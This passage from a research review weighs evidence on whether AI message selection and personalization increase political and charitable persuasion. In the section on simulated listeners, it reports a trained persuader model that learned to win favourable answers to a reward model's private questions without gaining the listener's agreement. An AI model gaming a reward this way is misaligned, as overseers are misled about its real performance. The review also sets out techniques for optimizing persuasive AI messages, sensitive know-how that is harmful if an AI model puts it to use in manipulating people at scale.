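GPT-4's forecasts also correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, where researchers observe behaviour outside a survey, and with differences in effect between demographic groups. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report a more encouraging 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. However, the models were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are often the subjects of persuasive political messages. Predicting the outcome of a whole experiment again differs from ranking the messages within one.

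Training on past experiments could improve the forecasts. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Their best model's predictions for studies it hadn't seen were 36 per cent more closely aligned with the distribution of people's answers. But a model can reproduce that distribution and still misjudge the small difference between two groups who read different messages. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title.

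### Convincing to judges, or convincing to readers?

A model can be good at predicting which text people call convincing but poor at predicting which text changes minds. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on four datasets, two of people's judgements of arguments and two of opinion change.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one of the opinion datasets in 2024. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it by a person or a language model, and rated their agreement again. Gong and colleagues used 3,882 pairs of before-and-after ratings, each from one reader of one argument. They counted an argument as successful if the reader's agreement rose by more than one point, and left out readers whose initial views were extreme.

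They compared GPT-4o with their own Persuasion Index, which scores text without a language model. It measures 55 features, such as statistics, hedges, polite phrases and urgent language, mostly with word lists and fixed rules. A simple statistical model then learns from each dataset how much weight to give each feature. The last column below shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, calculated from the published results.

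| Dataset | What counts as success | GPT-4o | Persuasion Index | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | People judge the argument more convincing | 85.5% | 77.5% | 52% |
| IBM | People rate the argument as higher quality | 65.0% | 59.0% | 51% |
| ChangeMyView | The poster awards a delta | 52.8% | 58.5% | 52% |
| Anthropic | Agreement rises by more than one point | 32.8% | 53.3% | 67% |

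GPT-4o did worse than chance on Anthropic's data because it predicted success in about 99 per cent of cases, although agreement rose enough to count as success in only a third. It was no more likely to predict success when an argument had worked than when it hadn't, so its predictions contained practically no information. A better prompt might help, since Gong and colleagues used a minimal one. Choosing between messages also requires only a ranking, and a model that overrates every message could still rank them correctly.

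The Persuasion Index did slightly better than its 53.3 per cent suggests. It predicted success in 54 per cent of the cases where the argument worked and 47 per cent of those where it didn't. If its scores follow a bell curve in both groups, it would rank a successful argument above an unsuccessful one about 55 per cent of the time. Some of this small advantage may come from recognising claims that are easy to argue for, which wouldn't help a sender choose between arguments for the same claim.

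Noise explains part of the contrast between the datasets. A delta or a changed rating comes from one person, so even a perfect scorer would find the opinion datasets harder to predict. But the features that predicted success also differed. Connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" were among the strongest predictors of which UKP argument people judged more convincing, but on ChangeMyView and Anthropic's data their effect was indistinguishable from zero. A scorer trained on people's judgements would therefore give higher scores for a tidy logical structure that may do little to change opinions.

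### Picking the winning Reddit reply

ChangeMyView allows a test much closer to choosing between messages, because two people often reply to the same post and only one earns a delta. Both replies then address the same person on the same issue. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* tests five models on 807 such pairs, which the dataset's creators had matched for similar vocabulary.

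When models were shown both replies and asked for the better one, they tended to choose whichever came second, regardless of content. Paraphrasing the replies several times didn't help, and accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent. The tournament in the Reddit experiment relied on comparisons of this kind. A sender can partly correct for the bias by asking again with the order reversed, but the Zurich researchers didn't report whether they did so.

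Scoring the replies separately worked better:

| Method | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Score the reply by itself | 54 to 57% |
| Also show the original post | 59 to 62% |
| Average the scores for six persuasion strategies | 61 to 63% |
| Feed the strategy scores to a small trained network | 61 to 65% |

Giving the scorer the original post made the clearest difference. A scorer can't easily tell whether a reply will persuade someone without knowing what that person thinks. The further improvements are less certain, because a test with 807 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points. The trained network significantly outperformed simple averaging for only one model, OpenAI's o3.

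Accuracy also varied by subject. The trained network was right 64 to 69 per cent of the time on food and culture but 59 to 65 per cent on economics and politics, where campaigns would want to use a scorer.

The ChangeMyView pairs come from a dataset published in 2016, so the models may have seen some of the threads during training. The researchers therefore also tested their method on Anthropic's newer data, where it explained 81 per cent of the variation in readers' final ratings. But the method received each reader's initial rating as an input. Most people's views change little after one short argument, so the initial rating alone might have predicted the final one almost as well. The researchers didn't report that comparison.

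They also tried to predict how much people donated to charity after a conversation, using only the persuader's side of it. These predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average donation for everyone (an R² of −0.19). Here the scorer had no earlier answer from the same person. Donations also depend heavily on the donor, so the result doesn't prove that the wording was irrelevant.

### Winning over the judges

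A scorer that predicts people's impressions will tend to give high scores to polished writing, which language models produce easily. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates on UK politics between 13 computer science students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium. They showed people pairs of excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker's arguments were more persuasive. After 9,702 judgements, the nine model set-ups held the top nine places.

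In a second ranking, for what the researchers call logical persuasiveness, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. The two model set-ups that people found most persuasive fell to 13th and 14th.

"Logical" here refers only to winning under formal debate rules, in which a speaker lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. Each model had to judge for itself whether it had done so. A model that gives way easily would rank low even if its arguments were sound. The gap between the rankings shows that the speakers who make the best impression aren't always the ones who win under the rules, so a scorer trained to predict one outcome may be bad at predicting the other. It doesn't show that the models were less persuasive than they seemed, because nobody measured whether the debates changed anyone's opinion.

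In some of the model set-ups, several agents, each a separate call to the language model, proposed sentences, and another agent chose the most persuasive ones. Compared with the same model working alone, this arrangement raised Grok-3's rating for subjective persuasiveness from 0.74 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made almost no difference to Mistral Medium's rating and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.96 to 0.86. The arrangement changed other things too, so these results don't show the effect of selection alone. But they give little reason to expect that the sentences a model chooses as most persuasive will reliably seem persuasive to readers, and even less reason to expect that they will influence them.

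People also disagreed a lot about the excerpts. Their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall ranking was still similar across most age and political groups, so a scorer could predict the average impression well but often be wrong about a particular reader.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Because human responses are slow and expensive to collect, some researchers use a language model to simulate the listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one, Qwen3-14B. The listener had a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pressured. It could accept a proposal, accept it with a condition, reject it or remain undecided.

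After each turn, the training program privately asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before, and rewarded the persuader when the probability of "yes" rose. The program also rewarded the final outcome and the quality of the persuader's strategy, as scored by a judge model. With this training, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best model without such training.

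Liu and colleagues then tried other listeners in 60 of the scenarios. The trained persuader won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B 52 per cent of the time, from GPT-5.6 Luna 75 per cent and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45 per cent. The 30-point gap between the last two is too large to be chance. With the same persuader and scenarios, the success rate depended heavily on which model played the listener. There is no obvious way to tell which of them, if any, responds as people would.

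These rates don't rule out using simulated listeners as scorers, because selection depends on how messages rank against each other rather than on how often they succeed. With each of the three listeners, the trained persuader beat every other persuader in the comparison. But this agreement might come from habits that language models share and people don't, and the experiment had no human listeners to check this against.

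The training also went wrong when the researchers doubled the weight given to the private questions. The listener reported just as favourable a view at the end, but full acceptance fell from 52.5 to 30 per cent. The persuader had learned to get favourable answers to the questions without getting the listener to agree. A scorer that relies on a listener's stated feelings could likewise favour messages that improve those feelings without changing the listener's decision.

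### What value of r is reasonable?

No study gives r for messages that one model writes about a single issue. The prediction tests allow a rough estimate, because there is a simple link between r and the share of pairs that a scorer ranks correctly. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal and the pairs are random,

r = sin(π × (share correct − 0.5)).

| Scorer and task | Share correct | Implied r |
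|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, political messages | 52 to 55% (assumed) | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Models, Reddit reply by itself | 54 to 57% | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Models, best strategy method on Reddit | 61 to 65% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Meta's reward model, ad clicks | 57% | 0.22 |

The range for practitioners is only an interpretation of "barely better than chance". The ad result concerns clicks rather than opinions.

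The highest Reddit figures probably overstate how well a model could select persuasive messages. The formula assumes random pairs, but each of these pairs contains one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. Deltas are uncommon, so the reply that earned one was probably well above average, which makes the pair easier to rank. If one reply in ten earns a delta, 61 to 65 per cent accuracy corresponds to an r of about 0.2 to 0.27. However, luck also affects which replies earn deltas, so the measured accuracy understates the scorer's ability to recognise a better argument.

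The Reddit replies also came from different people, whose skill and approach vary more than those of one model writing twelve drafts. If the drafts' effects vary half as much as the replies' effects and the scorer's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.4 falls to about 0.2.

The 2025 survey experiments scored messages with a fine-tuned GPT-4o, the only scorer here trained on measured changes in political opinion. Under the earlier assumptions, their results are consistent with an r of about 0.27 per turn for the Llama models and 0.08 for the commercial ones.

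A range of about 0.05 to 0.4 is therefore defensible for a single choice among competent messages on one issue. The lower half seems more likely for drafts from a polished commercial model. With sixteen candidates and an s of 2 percentage points, this range implies a gain of 0.2 to 1.4 points. A scorer trained on many competing messages on the same issue, each tested on thousands of readers, might do better.

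## Does fitting the message to the person add anything?

Personalization adds a little. In the largest test, giving the AI information about each participant raised its persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (pp), on a baseline of 8.5 pp. Several smaller studies seem to show larger effects, but most compare a well-matched message with a badly matched one, or an AI with a human. A sender can't learn from either comparison whether personalization beats sending everyone the same good message.

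### When matching helps

One way to personalize is to select the message that works best for each reader instead of the one that works best on average. This only helps if the best message differs between readers, so it adds little when one message is best for nearly everyone.

Suppose the net zero campaign has one message about energy costs and another about protecting nature. Its two readers are the woman worried about her heating bill and a man who spends his weekends birdwatching. The table shows effects in percentage points for two invented cases, which differ only in how the man responds.

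| Reader | Case 1: costs message | Case 1: nature message | Case 2: costs message | Case 2: nature message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman worried about bills | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Birdwatcher | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 7.5 | 5 |

In case 1, sending each reader their best message has an average effect of 8 points, 1 point more than sending both readers the costs message. In case 2, the costs message is best for both readers, so matching adds nothing.

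The two readers in case 2 still respond differently to the costs message (9 points against 6). *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics question personalized persuasion because it assumes that groups respond differently to the same message, which some earlier research disputes. Case 2 shows that personalization adds something only if readers also differ in which message moves them most.

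The apparent gain from matching depends on what the matched messages are compared with. In case 1, matched messages average 8 points and mismatched ones 5, a difference of 3 points. Compared with sending everyone the best single message, matching gains the sender 1 point.

Matched messages can beat mismatched ones even when matching is less persuasive than sending everyone the same message. Suppose that in case 2 a researcher assumes birdwatchers prefer the nature message. The "matched" messages then average 7 points and the "mismatched" ones 5.5, so matching seems to add 1.5 points. But sending both readers the costs message would have averaged 7.5.

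The gain formula from earlier in the report can be used to estimate how much personal information would help a scorer. Suppose the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, and a quarter of the variance is specific to the reader. A scorer without personal information can only predict the part shared across readers, which has a standard deviation of 1.73 pp. With 16 candidates, a perfect scorer would gain 3.5 pp with personal information and 3.1 pp without it. For a scorer with a correlation of 0.4 with both the shared and reader-specific parts, the gains would be 1.4 and 1.2 pp. Personal information would therefore add only 0.2 to 0.5 pp, even though readers' tastes differ noticeably.

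### Studies that report a gain

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages personalized by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. The paper reports four studies, made up of seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each on average. In the abstract, "non-personalized" could mean written for nobody in particular or written for a different kind of person. Only a comparison with messages written for nobody in particular would show that a sender gains by using people's profiles.

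In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) chose ten political ads from 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK. They used a language model to score how well each ad's text would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait. They measured the openness of 440 participants in one experiment and 804 in another, and asked them how persuasive each ad seemed.

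The researchers put each participant's and each ad's openness score on a standard scale, then took the distance between the two scores for each participant and ad. This distance helped predict how persuasive the ad seemed, even after accounting for the separate effects of the two scores.

This study compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, so it doesn't show whether matching would beat sending everyone the best of the ten. Participants also rated how persuasive the ads seemed, rather than reporting whether their own views had changed. A sender could still use the same kind of openness score to pick among AI-written ads, but the score would measure fit, so it would be useful only to the extent that fit predicts influence.

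*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line ads for an invented phone on 400 US participants. GPT-3.5 and human experts each wrote one ad for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. Each participant rated one ad and later took a personality test.

Participants high in openness rated the ad GPT-3.5 wrote for people high in openness more highly than other participants did. Their intention to buy the phone averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among the others. The ad written for people high in neuroticism had no such benefit. Participants high in neuroticism averaged 3.77 and the others 4.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

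These comparisons are between different people who saw the same ad. People high in openness may be keener on new phones, whichever ad they see. Showing that the matching worked would require comparing how the same kind of person responded to different ads. The experiment also had no generic ad.

In the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data won 64 per cent of the debates that weren't ties. The human debaters it was compared with had no such data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of personalization either.

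AI can beat human writers without personal data. In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between an AI-made phone ad and a human-made one, neither of them personalized, and 59.1 per cent preferred the AI's. This preference isn't directly comparable with winning a debate. Some of the AI's lead may also have come from selection, because one of the researchers had picked each AI ad from the output of three models.

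### Both comparisons in the same experiment

Few studies include both a generic message and a mismatched one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) includes both in two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 US participants. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities, rated how persuasive each post was, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

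GPT-4.5 wrote three of the six posts, and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was written for the participant's own profile, and one for a false profile. The profiles contained age group, gender, political leaning and whether the person was religious. The false profile was as different as possible from the participant's own, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

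The results from the second experiment differ between ratings and donations:

| Version of the post | Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | Share of the bonus donated, all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the participant's profile | 4.93 | 13.7% |
| Generic | 4.94 | 11.1% |
| Written for a false profile | 4.55 | 11.0% |

Matched posts were rated 0.38 points higher than mismatched ones, but no higher than generic ones. The whole difference came from false profiles lowering the ratings of the mismatched posts. Without generic posts for comparison, a study would have reported this difference as a benefit of personalization.

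For donations, almost all of the difference was a real gain over the generic posts. Personalized posts raised 23 per cent more money than generic ones, or only a quarter of a cent more per post. The total was fixed at ten cents, so participants might otherwise have given some of this extra money to the other charities. A charity competing for donations would still benefit, but total giving might not rise by as much.

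In the first experiment, donations didn't differ significantly between personalized and generic posts. Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why personalization did better the second time. But the human writers changed from students trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all the profiles, to members of the public, who wrote for people like themselves. This could have made the personalized human posts better, though the gain from personalization in the second experiment didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts. The different results could also plausibly be due to chance.

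False profiles lowered the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts in both experiments but didn't significantly lower those of human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have relied more heavily on the profile, which would make a mismatch more obvious. The drop in ratings is probably larger than a sender would usually see, because a real database is more likely to get one detail wrong than all four.

### Tests against a generic message

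In political persuasion, the evidence suggests that personalized messages have a small effect compared with generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) summarize their earlier experiment, in which a language model used people's demographic attributes to personalize political messages. Personalization did not make the messages more persuasive.

Teeny and Matz, who also worked on the ChatGPT studies, warned against treating this as proof that AI can't personalize effectively. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested only one model and one prompting method, and thought their result might be a lower bound on what language models can do.

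An experiment by Argyle and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. According to Meguellati and colleagues, it found that messages from GPT-3 changed attitudes, but personalized messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study had enough participants to detect a gain much smaller than a point. In Study 1, they gave the writing model each participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it. In Studies 2 and 3, they added nine details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial opinion, and how much the issue mattered to them. They also used personal information to fine-tune some models and to choose among replies.

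The pooled gain from all these methods was 0.43 pp (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). The highest estimate for any method in any study was 0.94 pp. Some estimates are imprecise, so a particular method in a particular study could have a gain above 1 pp, but the pooled result rules out a large average effect.

Dropouts don't explain the result. In Study 3, slightly more people left the personalized conversations than the generic ones (3.6% versus 3.0%). After the same correction for dropouts used in the selection results, the pooled gain was still 0.41 percentage points.

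The generic chatbots in this study also got information about participants during the conversation. People replied several times, and someone worried about heating bills would probably mention them. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the benefit of having information about people in advance, beyond what they reveal as they talk. A single email or ad can't adapt to replies, so advance information could help more there, but Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment gives little support for this in politics.

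### Giving the scorer personal information

In the 2025 study, the reward model received personal information in a random half of the conversations where it chose the replies. To prepare it for both cases, the researchers included the participant's initial opinion, their explanation and the nine details in about half of its training conversations.

The table shows how much more persuasive the personalized conversations were than the generic ones, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

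| Models | Study | No selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | +0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) | +0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 2 | +0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) | +0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Commercial | 2 | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) | +0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Commercial | 3 | +0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) | +0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

The last column probably combines the effects of a personalized scorer and personalized writing. The supplement describes randomly assigning each conversation once to a personalized or generic version, and its instructions for the writing model in these studies contain the same personal details. The "no selection" column also shows that the researchers personalized conversations that had no scorer. The writing model could therefore tailor its replies before the scorer chose among them.

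In precision-weighted averages, personalization added 0.67 pp with selection and 0.35 pp without it (the "no selection" column). The difference of 0.32 pp, with an interval of −0.27 to 0.90, is a rough estimate of what the scorer's information added. This estimate assumes that tailored writing helps equally whether or not a scorer then chooses among the replies.

Most of the apparent benefit comes from the Llama models. For them, selection added an estimated 2.7 pp in personalized conversations and about 1.9 pp in generic ones, a difference of 0.76 pp (−0.05 to 1.57). For the commercial models in Study 3, the difference was in the opposite direction (−0.42 pp, −1.35 to 0.51). Both results could be chance variation around the same small effect.

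A cleaner test would give the writing model no personal information and randomize only what the scorer receives. The scorer would then choose from the same kind of candidate messages in both groups, so any difference between the groups would come from how well it chose. But detecting a gain of 0.3 percentage points would take about 39,000 people per group, even with a residual standard deviation of 15 points.

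The training data also made it hard for the scorer to learn which arguments are more persuasive to some people than to others. The data contained about 28,000 personalized conversations on 707 issues, an average of about 40 per issue. A scorer trained on more data about each issue might do better.

### How much the comparison explains

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared personalized or matched messages with. The table lists each study's comparison.

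| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | "Non-personalized" messages | More influence |
| Simchon and colleagues | Worse-matched ads | Higher ratings for better matches |
| Meguellati and colleagues | The same ad, seen by people without the trait | Higher ratings for openness, not neuroticism |
| Salvi and colleagues | Humans without personal data | AI won 64% of debates that weren't ties |
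| Caffier and colleagues | Generic posts | No gain in ratings; more donations in one of two experiments |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Messages without personalization | No gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | A good generic message | Modest gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same models without personal data | +0.43 pp |

Fitting the message to the person produced either no gain or a modest one over a clearly generic message, except for donations in one experiment. In the Reddit experiment, personalized comments did about as well as generic ones, but the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

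Research on donations offers an even less suitable comparison. Caffier and colleagues cite a preprint by White and colleagues in which personalized chatbot conversations raised more money than non-personalized ones about an unrelated topic. This comparison measures the effect of the whole appeal, and a generic appeal might have raised just as much.

The comparison can't explain everything, because the studies also measured different outcomes. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, ratings and donations led to different conclusions about the same posts. The subject may matter too. People plausibly differ more in what attracts them to a phone or a charity than in which argument about taxation they find strongest, but none of these studies compared the subjects directly.

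### Would more personal data help?

Giving the AI more survey data about each participant made little difference in the 2025 study. Without selection, personalization added 0.36 percentage points in Study 1, where the AI had only the participant's opinion and explanation, and 0.35 points in Studies 2 and 3, where it had nine more details. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that details such as age and party add little once the AI has a person's opinion and explanation.

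A record of how someone responded to earlier messages might be more useful than another demographic detail. If statistics had repeatedly changed the woman's mind and personal stories hadn't, a scorer could use that directly instead of inferring it from her age or party. None of the studies here tested this kind of data, which would also be noisy.

Even with perfect data about readers, the gain from fitting messages to them is limited by how much they differ in which messages persuade them. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the variance was specific to the reader, a perfect scorer gained only about 0.5 pp from knowing these differences. If half were, it would gain about 1 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small result as evidence that people differ little in which messages persuade them, though it could also mean that their models were bad at using the differences.

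## Do the gains hold with stronger models and outside experiments?

Recent models persuade so well without selection that a half-point change makes little difference to their total effect. The gain shrinks much further outside paid experiments, because few people will hold a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot and most of the change in opinion fades within months.

### A strong model without selection

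In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released a study comparing AI with expert human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Its four preregistered experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions for about 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

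The human persuaders included ordinary participants, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts had time to research the issues and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points (pp) in the first two experiments. Debaters moved them 6.0 pp less than the AI did, and canvassers 5.9 pp less. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is clear, but the three-to-one ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

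The study shows how persuasive a well-prompted model is without selection, so it doesn't measure what selection adds. In the policy experiments, the researchers gave every model the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in 2025, and they describe no step in which a scorer chose among candidate messages.

That baseline is not clearly higher than in 2025. Without selection, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of 11.76 pp across eight prompts, and the facts-and-evidence prompt was about 2 pp better than the average prompt. Adding the two gives about 14 pp, although the two studies used different issues. If selection still added 0.63 pp, the 2025 average for commercial models, it would raise the effect from 13.9 to 14.5 pp, or by 5 per cent.

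The effect may be smaller than expected because the debaters wrote about as much as people usually do in a chat, while the AI sent long messages almost instantly. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and they tested debaters who had practised against the AI with a coaching tool.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with unlimited AI |
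|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. If the lost claims explain the whole 4.2 pp, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 pp. At that rate, an AI that makes 37 claims would need about seven more to gain 0.63 pp, while the limited AI would need about two. This calculation is rough because the limits also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies, but it fits the earlier suggestion that selection adds less when the prompt already asks for facts.

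Selection could matter more when messages have to be short. A text message has room for only one or two claims, so the model's choice of claims makes more difference. No experiment described so far compares the gains from selection for short and long replies.

The expert study also suggests that switching to a better pool of persuaders can help more than choosing the best one from the existing pool. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the effects of human persuaders of the same type had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp. By the earlier formula, an employer who could identify the best of sixteen canvassers without error would gain about 1.2 pp, a fifth of the gain from switching to the AI.

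Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a scorer trained on outcomes like these would be unlikely to rate true claims higher. Participants were also hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. A sender who wants messages to be both persuasive and accurate would have to check the facts separately.

The study produced data that could train a better scorer. Its first two experiments contain 6,489 conversations with the unlimited AI on ten issues, about 650 per issue, compared with about 80 for the 2025 scorer. The researchers published 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest, partly because someone could use transcripts with known outcomes to train persuasive models.

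### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3 points. An AI advantage of six points over trained experts is well outside that range.

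But the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one system. About 76 per cent of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. The review covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its search for studies ended in May 2025, months before the expert study began.

The format probably explains a good part of the contrast. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single messages, all shorter than 500 words, so the AI could not use its speed or produce dozens of claims. The expert study supports this explanation. In a randomized comparison, limiting the AI's messages removed 4.2 points of its 6.0-point advantage over debaters.

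The contribution of better models is harder to judge, because newer studies also tended to use conversations. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of model, format or topic when they examined each separately. Their combined analysis explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies, but it fitted six coefficients to twelve estimates, and they warn that it may be overfitted. It also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

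The review also mixes selected and unselected messages. Two of its twelve estimates come from Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination study, in which the researchers hand-picked GPT-3's ten best messages. Hölbling and colleagues recorded whether each study used personalization but not whether anyone had chosen among drafts, so their analysis can't show how much of a model's performance came from selection.

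### How long does the effect last?

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the expert study's participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. The remaining 0.4 pp could be due to chance. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

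Both follow-ups measured unselected messages, so it is unknown how long a gain from selection lasts. The simplest assumption is that it fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect. The closest follow-up evidence is the AI's lead over humans, which, like a selection gain, is a difference between two persuasive treatments. That lead fell from 5.6 to 1.5 pp, so about 27 per cent remained, compared with 15 per cent of the AI's whole effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the lead faded more slowly.

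Selection could also produce changes that fade faster. The 2025 scorer was trained on opinions recorded immediately after the conversation, so its training data didn't distinguish replies with lasting effects from those with brief ones. If 40 per cent of a 0.6 pp gain survived for a month, detecting it would require about 61,000 people in each group at the follow-up, even with a residual standard deviation of 15 points.

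### Conversations persuade more but reach fewer people

A conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a single AI-written message. In the 2025 study, its advantage over a 200-word message was 2.94 percentage points in one comparison and 3.60 in another. This made conversation 41 to 52 per cent more effective, depending on the model (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The advantage is several times the average gain from message selection on commercial models.

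The comparison assumes that everyone takes part, as paid participants do. A conversation has an effect of about 9 pp and a message about 6 pp, so the message has the larger total effect if it reaches more than one and a half times as many people. In practice, the difference in reach is likely to be far larger than that, because reading a short message takes a minute and holding a conversation takes about ten.

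Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is much harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He accepts that AI persuasion is real and cheap, citing a study of political campaigns by Zhongren Chen and colleagues. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This suggests that the difficulty of getting attention makes AI persuasion more expensive but not useless. If selection made each conversation 6 per cent more effective at no extra cost, it would reduce the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter to about $45 to $70.

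Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants have volunteered their attention and are unlikely to hold strong views, and the AI can write long paragraphs to people who trust it by default. But if trust in AI explained the results, the AI shouldn't have beaten humans in the expert study, where participants didn't know which they were talking to.

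Tadepalli's evidence from outside the laboratory comes mostly from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7 per cent replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached a sizeable real audience.

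The reply rate is the most useful of these figures. The election results are weak evidence about chatbots, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and most of the money went on ads. Even a very persuasive chatbot would have too small an effect to detect in the totals. If 1.7 per cent of voters talked to one and it moved each of them by 10 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.17 points, far less than a four-point polling error. The influence operations also failed to reach many people, so they show little about what would have happened if they had.

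### From a survey gain to a real electorate

Suppose a campaign's chatbot has an effect of 10 percentage points on people who talk to it, and selection adds 0.6 points. The campaign texts a million voters, and 1.7 per cent reply. Assume 40 per cent of any change remains after one month, as with GPT-4o in 2025, and 15 per cent after five to ten months, as in the expert study.

| Average change in opinion | Chatbot without selection | Added by selection |
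|---|---|---|
| Among people who talk to the chatbot | 10 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Across all million voters | 0.17 pp | 0.010 pp |
| Across all voters after one month | 0.068 pp | 0.004 pp |
| Across all voters after five to ten months | 0.026 pp | 0.0015 pp |

After one month, the estimated effect of selection is 0.6 × 0.017 × 0.4, or about 0.004 pp. If a one-point change in opinion made a person one percentage point more likely to vote the campaign's way, selection would add about 41 votes per million people after a month, and the chatbot itself about 680. Opinions on a policy probably affect votes much less.

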